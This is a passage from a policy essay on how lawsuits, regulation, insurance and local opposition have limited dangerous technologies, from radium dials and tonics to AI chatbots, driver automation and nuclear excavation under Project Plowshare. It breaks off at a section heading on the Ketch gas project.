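The suits cost US Radium very little per worker. The lump sums that DeVille and Steiner record for injured painters and their families total $67,500. Spread over 800 women, that is about $84 each, or roughly three weeks' pay. For a woman who painted for a year, it is about a seventh of a cent per dial. Annuities, medical bills and a handful of other settlements would raise the figure, but even if they doubled it, liability would have added much less to the price of a watch than the painter's wage did. In the earlier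 formula, λ was close to zero, mainly because most victims never identified their illness or did so too late.

### The Illinois case

Painters in Ottawa, Illinois, waited even longer for compensation. By 1925 Radium Dial had employed about 1,000 young women, and its Ottawa plant was making 4,300 dials a day. Illinois Issues' *The Radium Girls* reports that the company had doctors examine the painters from 1925 and told one painter, Peg Looney, that she was very healthy, although she had tested positive for radiation. In 1931 the company fired Catherine Donohue because of her limp.

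Illinois law was a further obstacle. In April 1935 the state's Supreme Court rejected a $50,000 claim by another painter, Inez Vallat. The law behind her claim required employers to use reasonable and approved methods of preventing occupational disease, but the court found this wording too vague to enforce. The legislature replaced the law the following year.

Donohue then brought a claim before the Illinois Industrial Commission, which decided workers' compensation cases. She weighed 71 pounds at a hearing in February 1938, and collapsed when someone asked her doctor about her chances of recovery. The commission awarded her $5,661 and a pension of $277 a year for life, according to WNIJ, an Illinois public radio station. It added $730 in July, when it rejected Radium Dial's first appeal. Donohue died later that month. The company kept appealing until the US Supreme Court declined to hear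 the case on 23 October 1939, according to Infinite Women's *Catherine Wolfe Donohue*.

Winning did not guarantee payment. Radium Dial had closed its Ottawa plant and opened another in New York. According to an anonymous online account of the case, the company had been unable to find an insurer and had left a $10,000 deposit with the commission, which could not collect money outside Illinois. Four other women won their claims. If each award had been as large as Donohue's, the five would have totalled about $32,000, about three times the deposit. If the account is right, Radium Dial was in effect a firm that could not pay, at least in Illinois.

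The company's former president had meanwhile opened another dial-painting business in Ottawa, called Luminous Processes, which operated into the 1970s.

### Why radium paint outlasted the lawsuits

The scandal led dial painters to stop shaping their brushes with their lips. US Radium's president wrote in 1928 that the company had forbidden the practice after it learned of the illnesses in early 1924. His claim was self-interested, but Rowland also reports that the industry gave up the practice soon after 1925. The change greatly reduced how much radium workers swallowed. By the time of Rowland's review, researchers had found no radium-induced cancer in anyone who entered the industry after 1925.

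The 1928 settlement and the Illinois awards came too late to explain this change. The first two suits, filed in early 1925, may have contributed, along with Martland's findings and the newspaper reports. There is no good way to separate their effects, because reporters covered the suits and the suits relied on the medical findings. It also helped that the remedy was cheap, since a company could protect its painters by changing their tools and still sell dials.

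Publicity also made it hard for US Radium to hire workers, which Rowland gives as the reason the company closed its Orange plant by 1926. But large customers had begun painting their own dials around 1920, and by 1923 or 1924 only a few painters were left at the plant already. The company moved to New York and continued at a smaller scale.

In a 1929 report on radium poisoning, the federal Commissioner of Labor Statistics strongly suggested that the public did not need radium dials and that the United States should prohibit making or importing them, but no ban followed. His investigators had visited 31 plants and found 23 deaths and 19 living victims. The Public Health Service had held a conference on the subject in December 1928, which set up one committee to investigate working conditions and another to recommend protective measures.

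Then the Second World War sharply increased demand for instruments that pilots and sailors could read in the dark. The records of dial workers whom scientists identified but never measured give a rough idea of the change. Of these workers, 35 started between 1935 and 1939, compared with 804 between 1940 and 1944.

To protect the new workers, an advisory committee to the National Bureau of Standards set a limit in 1941 on how much radium a person's body could safely contain. The committee, which included Martland and Flinn, reviewed 27 people who had carried radium for many years. The seven who still carried 0.5 microcuries or less had no symptoms, while the 20 who carried 1.2 microcuries or more all did. The committee chose a limit of 0.1 microcuries, a fifth of the highest amount that had caused no visible harm.

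The margin of safety was larger than that. Rowland's formula gives a rough estimate that someone who still has 0.5 microcuries after twenty years originally absorbed about 95 microcuries, which is close to the level below which he found cancer very unlikely. The committee applied its limit to workers at all times, including soon after exposure, so the permitted intake was far smaller than the amounts these seven people had survived. Evidence from the dial painters' injuries thus allowed the industry to expand again with much less danger.

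Manufacturers replaced radium paint with better substitutes, mostly in the 1960s. They used promethium-147 and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, both of which nuclear reactors can make. The beta particles from these materials cannot get through a watch glass, whereas radium and its decay products also emit penetrating gamma rays. Half of the tritium decays in 12 years and half of the promethium in less than three. Radium lasts far longer, but this was little use in a watch because its radiation wears out the zinc sulphide and the paint stops glowing.

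Manufacturers had a safety reason to switch from radium, and the new materials let them keep making luminous dials. Without a substitute, the armed forces would probably have kept their radium dials, as they had in the 1940s despite the publicity. Federal licensing does not explain the change, because the Atomic Energy Commission had authority over materials made in reactors but not over radium. Congress gave its successor authority over radium only in 2005.

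### Radithor and Eben Byers

Radium tonics followed a different course because they served no useful purpose. Early in the twentieth century, many doctors thought that small amounts of radium could treat arthritis, high blood pressure and other complaints. A 1915 advertisement for radium preparations carried a statement of acceptance by the American Medical Association. C. Everett Field, a New York physician, reported in 1926 that he had given 6,000 radium injections.

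The most notorious tonic was Radithor, which William Bailey sold from East Orange, New Jersey, from 1925. He falsely claimed to have a doctorate and had already been to prison for taking deposits on cars he could not build. Every half-ounce bottle contained at least one microcurie each of radium-226 and radium-228 in distilled water, according to ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)*, which draws on research by the physician Roger Macklis. Bailey sold more than 400,000 bottles at a dollar each, with a profit margin of about 400%.

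Few of his customers were likely to develop cancer. If the two isotopes did equal damage, someone would have had to drink about 250 bottles to absorb 100 microcuries. At the recommended rate of one a day, that would have taken more than eight months and cost $250, or about fifty days' pay for a dial painter. Radium's price therefore kept many people from taking a dangerous dose, though not Eben Byers, the wealthy president of a Pittsburgh steel company.

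Byers began drinking Radithor in December 1927, after injuring his arm, and averaged three bottles a day for two years, or about 2,200 bottles. After exhuming his body in 1965, scientists calculated that he had swallowed about 5,000 microcuries of radium, or roughly 2,500 bottles' worth, which is close to that total. He stopped in 1930, when his teeth began falling out. Surgeons had removed most of his jaw by September 1931, when, according to Time's *Radium Drinks*, a Federal Trade Commission lawyer interviewed him at his home.

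On 19 December 1931, in docket 1750, the commission ordered Bailey to stop claiming that Radithor was harmless or had therapeutic value. Bailey did not contest the charges. Byers's death on 31 March 1932 was national news.

### What the law could reach

The commission had to act against Bailey's advertising because no federal law required a medicine to be safe. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 prohibited false statements about what a medicine contained. A 1912 amendment also prohibited false claims about what a medicine could cure, but the government had to prove that the seller intended to deceive. Radithor did contain radium, and Bailey offered $1,000 to anyone who could show that it contained less than he promised.

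The commission's powers were also narrow. Congress had created it to prevent unfair competition, and in May 1931 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had to show harm to a seller's competitors as well as to the public (*FTC v. Raladam*, 283 U.S. 643, a case about a slimming remedy). Bailey might have used this ruling to fight the order.

Congress closed both gaps in 1938. The Wheeler-Lea Act allowed the commission to act against advertising that deceived consumers, even if it harmed no competitor. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act banned medicines that were dangerous when used as the label directed. It also required a company to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new drug. The company could start selling after a waiting period, normally 60 days, unless the agency objected. Regulators could therefore judge a new drug's safety before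 the first sale instead of after an injury, and a seller no longer gained by keeping quiet about the dangers.

Byers's death strengthened the case for reform, and the agency included Radithor in an exhibition of harmful products that it lacked the power to ban. But Congress debated new legislation for five years without passing it. The decisive push came in 1937, when Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid and never tested, killed more than 100 people.

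### Why the tonics disappeared

ORAU's dates suggest that the 1931 order came too late to explain why production of Radithor ended, although ORAU calls the order probably the "final nail in the coffin" for the product. Bailey Radium Laboratories seems to have operated only until 1930 or early 1931. Bailey may have stopped because he expected trouble from the commission, which must have started work on the case before it issued the order. The 1938 laws could keep similar products off the market, but they came too late to have ended this one.

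Bailey blamed the Depression. That is plausible for a luxury that cost a dollar a day, but he had an obvious reason to prefer it to the other explanation, that customers had learned his product was poisonous. The order did not drive him out of the business. He founded three more companies selling radioactive products in the early 1930s, though all of them soon failed.

Field's experience suggests that publicity was another cause. His radium practice was profitable until the late 1920s, when the dangers of swallowing radium became widely known. That was before the commission's order, before Byers's death and mostly before the Depression. The dial painters' suits may therefore have hurt radium medicine more than radium dials, although the women never sued a tonic maker. Some doctors still defended radium. C. C. Moyar, who had prescribed Radithor to Byers, denied that radium had killed his patient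 and said he had drunk as much Radithor himself.

The cost of radium does not explain the decline. Radium sold for around $70,000 a gram in the mid-1920s, so the radium-226 in a bottle of Radithor cost Bailey about seven cents. New mines in Canada made radium much cheaper during the 1930s, which should have helped anyone still selling tonics.

The pressure to end the trade in radium tonics came mostly from the risk to the people who bought them, and the public lost nothing when it ended. Hospitals kept using radium's radiation to destroy tumours. The historian Cantor describes how Congress authorized $200,000 in 1937 to buy radium for the new National Cancer Institute, which lent most of it to hospitals for routine treatment. Hospitals later replaced radium with cobalt-60, caesium-137 and other reactor-made materials, which were cheaper and easier to handle safely.

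## Liability and insurance as limits on AI products

Most of the radium painters could not sue successfully because they learned too late what had made them ill. People who sue AI developers usually know which product they blame, and chat logs or vehicle data often record what it did. Plaintiffs still have to persuade a court that the product was defective or its maker was careless, and that the defect or carelessness caused the injury.

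### What a claimant has to prove

In most US states, an injured person can bring two main kinds of claim. For negligence, the claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused a loss that the law compensates. For strict product liability, the claimant need not prove carelessness, but must show that the developer sold a product, that its design or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the harm. Many courts judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury at an acceptable cost. For a chatbot that plays a romantic partner, the alternative might be an age check or a rule that stops the role-play when a user mentions suicide.

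It is unclear whether software counts as a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia. The court distinguished the ideas in a book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might also be a product. A chatbot has something in common with both books and charts, because it is a designed tool that produces text.

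Causation is often harder to prove than a defect. The claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defect and that it was a foreseeable result. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so anyone else's carelessness does not count as its legal cause. They make exceptions, for example where the defendant had a special duty to protect that person. A claimant can use a chat log to prove what the chatbot wrote, but needs other evidence to show what the user would have done without the chatbot.

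Liability also depends on the type of loss. Courts readily award compensation for death, bodily injury and property damage, but are much more reluctant to award it for purely financial loss or for distress without any other injury.

### The Character.AI rulings

Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, most of them created by other users. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In 2024 the founders and dozens of employees moved to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

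Weeks later, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long and intimate exchanges with the app's chatbots. The Dispatch lists strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices among her claims.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions" within it, so Garcia could sue over the app's design but not simply over what a chatbot had said. The judge wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech at that stage, although the Free Speech Center notes that she let the company invoke its users' right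 to receive that output. Google remained a defendant. Futurism reported that the judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which meant assuming that everything the claimant alleged was true. No jury decided whether the app had caused Setzer's death. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades, and that the judge gave the free-speech question only a cursory look. The law professor Eric Goldman thought the ruling would encourage more suits. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he wrote that early victories might give claimants false hope, or that their lawyers might eventually "extinguish the AI industry".

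Character.AI and Google agreed around the start of 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case in October 2026. As in New Jersey in 1928, settling spared the defendants a verdict that later claimants could have cited. It also meant that no higher court ruled on the speech question.

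### Limits on under-18s

In October 2025, Character.AI began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18, and it eventually ended them. This was restraint, because the company gave up a popular use of a working product over harm to its users.

The lawsuits probably contributed, but the company also faced pressure from the government. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots the month before the company announced its decision, and senators had introduced a bill to ban them for minors the day before the announcement. The company had good reason to expect a ban as well as further damages.

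State governments then sued too. Kentucky filed its suit in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first case of this kind by a state. Jones reports that Kentucky accuses the company of collecting data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent and using minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model. A state making such claims does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case.

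### The bankruptcy and the auction

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Readers can judge from the accounts how much the legal problems mattered.

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, describes the chief executive's sworn declaration. In August 2026 the company earned $5.3 million, about half from subscriptions and half from advertising, and lost $8–9 million. Its costs were therefore about $14 million. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays further figures from the declaration: between January and August, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff. That comes to an average of $9.5 million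 a month for those two items alone:

$9.5 million − $5.3 million = $4.2 million.

Even if all of Character.ai's other expenses had been legal bills, eliminating them would still have left the company losing about $4 million a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company called legal costs a contributing factor but described its business as unsustainable even without them.

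Legal trouble could still have affected when the company failed. Many AI start-ups survive large losses by raising more money, and Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators deterred investors. Liability may therefore have done more damage by scaring off investors than through the payments it required. But investors also had commercial reasons to stay away, because the founders had left and the app earned only about 44 cents a month from each of its 12 million active users.

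Character.AI's bankruptcy has not ended its service. On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, its brand and its AI models. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, calls the buyer a mystery company. It bid more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that the app will keep running and that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

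The company has asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). People with old claims must then generally seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the buyer, except for any liabilities the buyer agrees to take on. The two sales bring in $44.7 million in cash. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million, so some creditors may not be paid in full. Without those debts, a new owner might be able to run the app profitably even though the first could not.

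State attorneys general are seeking more than money in Character.AI's bankruptcy. In October a coalition of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The draft contract for buyers included none of the states' nine conditions (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). On 20 November the states asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on them, from the sale. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models built from improperly obtained data. Unlike damages, which only take money from the owner, such an order would directly restrict the technology.

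### Suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces similar claims but has far more money. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued it in August 2025, and many others followed. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's death, and Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* described "mounting litigation". CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's allegation that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

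Other claimants blame ChatGPT's medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died. They say ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, also from Law360, reports a pastor's claim that the chatbot's advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive blood clot in the lung. These claims avoid the special difficulty of suicide, and a court can compare the advice with what a competent doctor would have said. But the claimant must still show that the advice, rather than the illness, caused the harm.

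OpenAI has responded with changes to ChatGPT but has not stopped offering it to teenagers. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine suit was filed. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o, the model that several claimants blamed, although it gave low use as the reason.

Damages alone are unlikely to make such a company withdraw its main product. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 200 claimants a year each win $10 million. The company would owe $2 billion a year, or $2 per user. It could absorb this if each user brought in much more than $2, but it would have good reason to spend several hundred million dollars on precautions that halved the number of injuries. Character.AI earned about $5 per user in a year, so damages of $2 per user would have taken two-fifths of its revenue.

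### Driving automation: Cruise and Tesla

Car crashes are easier cases for claimants, because courts have long experience with them and vehicles record their own movements. But liability has changed driving automation less than one might expect from the size of the awards.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying the company had misrepresented how safe its cars were. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. It reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million, and later admitted filing a false report about the crash.

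General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion in the company. General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. The settlement was about a thousandth of that investment, so damages are an unlikely explanation. The suspension hurt Cruise more, because it lost a year while Waymo, which kept its permits, expanded. Closing Cruise would have saved General Motors about $1 billion a year even without the crash. This was mainly abandonment, though a safety regulator had made the business much less attractive. General Motors has since absorbed Cruise and uses its technology for driver assistance in private cars.

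Tesla lost a much larger case. In 2019 a driver in Florida dropped his phone and reached for it while his Tesla was using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury put the compensatory damages at $129 million and assigned Tesla a third of the blame:

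0.33 × $129 million + $200 million in punitive damages ≈ $243 million.

In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had already said it would appeal, and it has settled several other Autopilot cases since the trial.

The award was slightly less than Tesla's average daily revenue, and Tesla continued to sell driver assistance. It dropped the Autopilot name in early 2026, after California's motor vehicle regulator threatened to suspend its sales licence for 30 days over misleading marketing. Losing a month of sales in its largest American market would have cost Tesla more than the verdict.

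### New liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts still dispute whether software is one. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. Products already on the market by then remain under the 1985 rules unless someone modifies them substantially.

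Under the directive, claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but they do not have to prove carelessness. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose what it knows, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. Compensation covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data, and member states can no longer cap the total. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, though some radium cancers took twice that long.

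The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to cover claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts presume that a company's breach of a duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. It mattered most for harms outside the product rules, such as the unlawful rejection of a job applicant by an AI system. People harmed in these ways must still rely on ordinary national law.

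The United States has no equivalent federal law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). For example, a developer would be liable if its AI agent broke into a stranger's computer while carrying out a routine task. If this liability did not depend on carelessness, the victim would not have to reconstruct how the developer trained and tested the model. The draft would also cover people who never agreed to the developer's terms of use.

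### When insurers exclude AI

Most businesses that use AI do not develop it, and they depend on ordinary insurance to cover the accidents they cause. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted an even broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professionals. Each insurer chooses whether to add such clauses, so a business may have cover that its competitor lacks.

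Insurers have little data on past AI losses to set prices with. They also worry that many customers will claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year and very rarely more than $130 million. Now suppose all the clinics use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it injures a patient at every clinic. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but in a year when the flaw causes those injuries, the insurer owes $10 billion.

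A lack of insurance can stop a use of AI that would be worthwhile on average. Suppose a hospital could save $1 million a year by letting AI read some scans without a radiologist, with a 1% chance each year of a $30 million judgment. If insurance costs $400,000 a year, the hospital gains $600,000. Without insurance, its expected loss is $300,000 a year and its average gain is higher, at $700,000, but a single judgment could close the hospital, so a cautious board would refuse. The hospital's lenders may also require it to be insured, and its doctors may be unwilling to rely on a system that their own malpractice policies exclude.

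Exclusions therefore affect a well-run hospital more than a start-up with few assets, which might go bankrupt after an accident. A law requiring insurance would remove that difference, as it did for Texas drillers.

These limits may not last. Some insurers sell policies for AI, and more will probably do so as they collect data on losses. Insurers can require testing or human review, in which case a hospital would deploy a safer version of the system. A government that wanted faster deployment could also agree to cover the largest losses, as the United States did for nuclear reactors.

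### Harms that liability does not reach

Liability works poorly when each victim loses very little. If an AI system overcharges 50 million people by $5 each, the total is $250 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $5. Class actions and state governments can combine such claims, but only if somebody notices the overcharging. Courts would also struggle to put a dollar value on harms such as a general loss of trust in photographs.

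Sometimes nobody can tell which system caused a harm, or whether any did. A scam victim may never learn which model wrote the message. It is also hard to claim compensation when a product raises the rate of an injury that has other causes, as when a factory raises a town's cancer rate. If a chatbot increases the rate of some injury among its users by a fifth, the chance that it caused any one claimant's injury is only one in six, too low for the usual "more likely than not" test. Without other evidence, the company would have to pay only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk.

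The harm may also cost more than the company can pay. A deliberately spread disease or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid could cost far more than the roughly $20 billion that Trout expects commercial insurers to cover for one company.

**Open-weight models** are the hardest case for liability. Someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and use it anonymously, while the original developer may be abroad, have little money, or have had no realistic way to prevent the misuse. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but not a company that builds such software into a product it sells. Character.AI had switched to adapting open-weight models to save money, and claimants could still sue it. Liability can therefore restrain an ordinary business that uses an open-weight model, but not an anonymous attacker.

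### The risk to useful products

Liability can also remove products that do more good than harm. The American aircraft maker Cessna, for example, stopped producing piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits, some of them over aircraft that were decades old. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over small planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna soon resumed production. This is good evidence that liability had mattered, although demand for new planes had also been weak in the 1980s.

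AI health advice could follow the same path because the developer pays for the harm but collects little of the benefit. Suppose a chatbot's advice saves 1,000 people a year from serious illness and seriously injures 10 others, who each win $5 million in damages. If health questions bring in only $30 million a year, the developer loses $20 million by answering them. It may therefore set the chatbot to refuse them, and the 1,000 people the advice would have helped would have nobody to sue.

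Companies can also reduce their liability without making anyone safer. A developer might move the risk to its customers by contract, or add so many warnings that people ignore them.

### Deployments that liability could restrain

Liability is most promising where the injury is serious, the victim and the product are easy to identify, and the developer or user has money to lose:

| Deployment | Why a claim could succeed | Likely effect |
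|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots for minors | Logs show the conversations; age checks are a cheap alternative; states can sue too | Companies exclude minors or limit what they can do |
| Chatbots that give individual treatment advice | Physical injury; a doctor's standard for comparison | Refusals, referrals to doctors, or licensed services with insurance |
| Diagnosis without a doctor's review | The hospital is solvent and depends on insurance | Delay until cover is available |
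| Driver assistance sold as self-driving | Vehicle data; familiar law; large awards | Better monitoring of drivers and more careful marketing |
| Agents with access to outside systems | Identifiable damage, if activity logs survive | Tighter permissions and human approval |

The clearest of these effects so far is that Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors. The company lost those users but could still serve adults.

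## Public opposition: nuclear excavation and gas wells in the United States

Unlike the families who sued Character.AI after a child had died, people living near the planned sites of Project Plowshare, the American programme of peaceful nuclear explosions, could object before anyone came to harm. They helped to stop a planned harbour in Alaska, forced a gas company to abandon its chosen site in Pennsylvania, and won a vote in Colorado that still restricts nuclear explosions there. Protest explains only part of Plowshare's end, because the programme also failed to produce anything that customers would buy.

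*“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023) counts 35 explosives in 27 tests between December 1961 and May 1973. Few of the tests attempted a civilian task. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, 15 tests developed explosives, six studied excavation and three tried to release natural gas. All but four of the 27 tests took place at the government's test site in Nevada. *The Off-Site Plowshare and Vela Uniform Programs* (Beck, Edwards and King, 2011) identifies 170 projects that officials planned or carried out elsewhere, some for a related programme on detecting underground explosions. Many involved little or no work on the ground.

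### How a buried explosion digs or breaks rock

To make a crater, engineers bury the explosive fairly close to the surface. In the Sedan test of July 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran Plowshare, placed a 104-kiloton explosive, about seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, 194 metres down in desert gravel. The heat turned the surrounding ground to gas, which pushed the surface upwards. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, the ground rose into a dome 90 metres high, then burst and threw out more than 10 million tonnes of material, leaving a crater 100 metres deep and 390 metres wide. A shallower explosion would have lost more of its energy to the air, and the ground above a much deeper one would have bulged and fallen back.

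Digging this way looked cheap because a large nuclear explosive costs little more than a small one. In 1964 the AEC expected to charge $350,000 for 10 kilotons and $600,000 for 2,000 kilotons. Engineers estimated that the width of a crater grows with the explosive's energy to the power 1/3.4. For 200 times the energy, the crater is therefore

200^(1/3.4) ≈ 4.8 times as wide.

It also holds about a hundred times as much earth, for 1.7 times the price of the explosive.

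The explosive was only part of the cost, however. In 1969 the Army's engineers estimated that nuclear excavation of a harbour on the Hawaiian island of Molokai would cost $21.4 million, including radiation safety, compared with $16.9 million for ordinary methods, and would take 18 months longer. They still recommended further studies, partly because building the harbour this way would demonstrate the technique.

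A nuclear explosion that digs a crater releases some radioactive material into the air. Dust from the Sedan test reached Iowa and South Dakota. *We're Going to Work Miracles*, an article in the magazine Distillations (2024), reports that radioactive iodine appeared in milk in Utah, where state officials promised to withdraw contaminated food and bill the AEC.

For gas wells, engineers placed the explosive much deeper, so that the rock above would contain the explosion. The explosion vaporises and melts rock, opening a roughly spherical cavity. Molten rock collects at the bottom and hardens into glass, trapping much of the radioactive material. As the hot gas cools and its pressure falls, the roof collapses. Rock keeps falling until rubble fills the space, leaving a tall column of broken rock, called a chimney, with cracks running outwards.

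The chimney helps because gas moves extremely slowly through dense rock, and an ordinary well is only a few centimetres wide. At Gasbuggy, the first gas test, the chimney was about 50 metres across and 100 metres high, so the gas had a much larger surface to escape through and far less solid rock to cross.

### Why tritium stayed in the gas

Pell names three radioactive gases that the glass did not trap and operators could not filter out: xenon-133, krypton-85 and tritium. Xenon-133 was the least troublesome because half of it decays in about five days, so operators could wait. Krypton-85 takes 11 years to lose half its radioactivity, and a chemical filter cannot catch it because it reacts with almost nothing.

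Tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen, was the worst problem. Natural gas is mostly methane, which has four hydrogen atoms. In the hot chimney, some tritium atoms change places with ordinary hydrogen atoms. The resulting methane burns and reacts almost exactly like ordinary methane, so a filter that removed it would also remove the fuel.

Operators had two partial remedies. They could burn off the first and most contaminated gas at the well, which released the tritium into the air, or they could dilute the rest. Mixing one part of contaminated gas with nine parts of clean gas would cut each household's exposure by 90%, but ten times as many households would be exposed.

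### Chariot: a harbour that nobody had requested

Project Chariot, the AEC's first serious plan for nuclear excavation, would have blasted a harbour at Cape Thompson, on the north-west coast of Alaska. An early design used 2.4 megatons of explosives. By November 1960 the AEC had reduced this to one explosive of 200 kilotons and four of 20 kilotons each.

The physicist Edward Teller directed the Livermore laboratory in California, where much of the work took place. He promised that the harbour would help companies mine coal. Residents pointed out that the sea there froze for nine months of the year and that the coal was far away. According to Distillations, Teller struggled to justify the project except as proof that it could be done.

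The Inupiat village of Point Hope was 48 kilometres away, and its people hunted caribou on the land, which the AEC called a wasteland far from any homes. The villagers knew about the 1954 bomb test at Bikini Atoll, which had spread fallout over inhabited islands. They formed a village council, wrote letters and questioned the AEC's right to use the land. At a meeting in March 1960, Kitty Kinneeveauk told officials, "I'm pretty sure you don't like to see your homeland blasted".

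Biologists at the University of Alaska objected that the AEC had made no plans to study the effects on living things. The AEC agreed to pay for the research, which filled 1,200 pages. The biologists found that lichens in the area already held fallout from weapons tests elsewhere. Lichens have no roots and take much of their food from air and rain, so they collect whatever falls on them. Caribou ate the lichens, people ate the caribou, and the radioactivity had built up in their bodies.

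This undermined the AEC's main safety argument, which was that a remote site was safe because few people lived near it. The people who did live nearby depended on a food chain that concentrated fallout, so they faced more danger than their distance from the explosion suggested.

By 1962 the AEC had put Chariot on indefinite hold, but it never formally cancelled the project. Opposition is a good explanation, because the AEC had wanted to go ahead and residents and biologists had forced it to answer questions first. The project also had few supporters outside the AEC, because the harbour had no commercial use, and Sedan had given engineers much of the information about craters they wanted from Chariot. The ecological studies may have mattered as much for the time they took as for their findings, since the AEC needed the explosion less by the time the biologists had done most of their work.

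Other excavation plans did not get much further. In 1963 California's highway department and a railway company studied a 3.4-kilometre cutting through the Bristol Mountains, which would have needed about 22 explosions. The government removed the project from the budget in 1965. That year the Palanquin test in Nevada released more radioactivity than planners had predicted, and the cloud nearly crossed into Canada. *The Nuclear Testing Program*, a chapter in a US report on nuclear testing, attributes the end of cratering tests to Schooner, a 1968 explosion that spread radioactivity beyond the test site. Such fallout could also have violated the 1963 test-ban treaty. The tests kept showing that engineers could not contain the fallout, so residents did not have to block each new crater.

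### Ketch: losing a site in Pennsylvania

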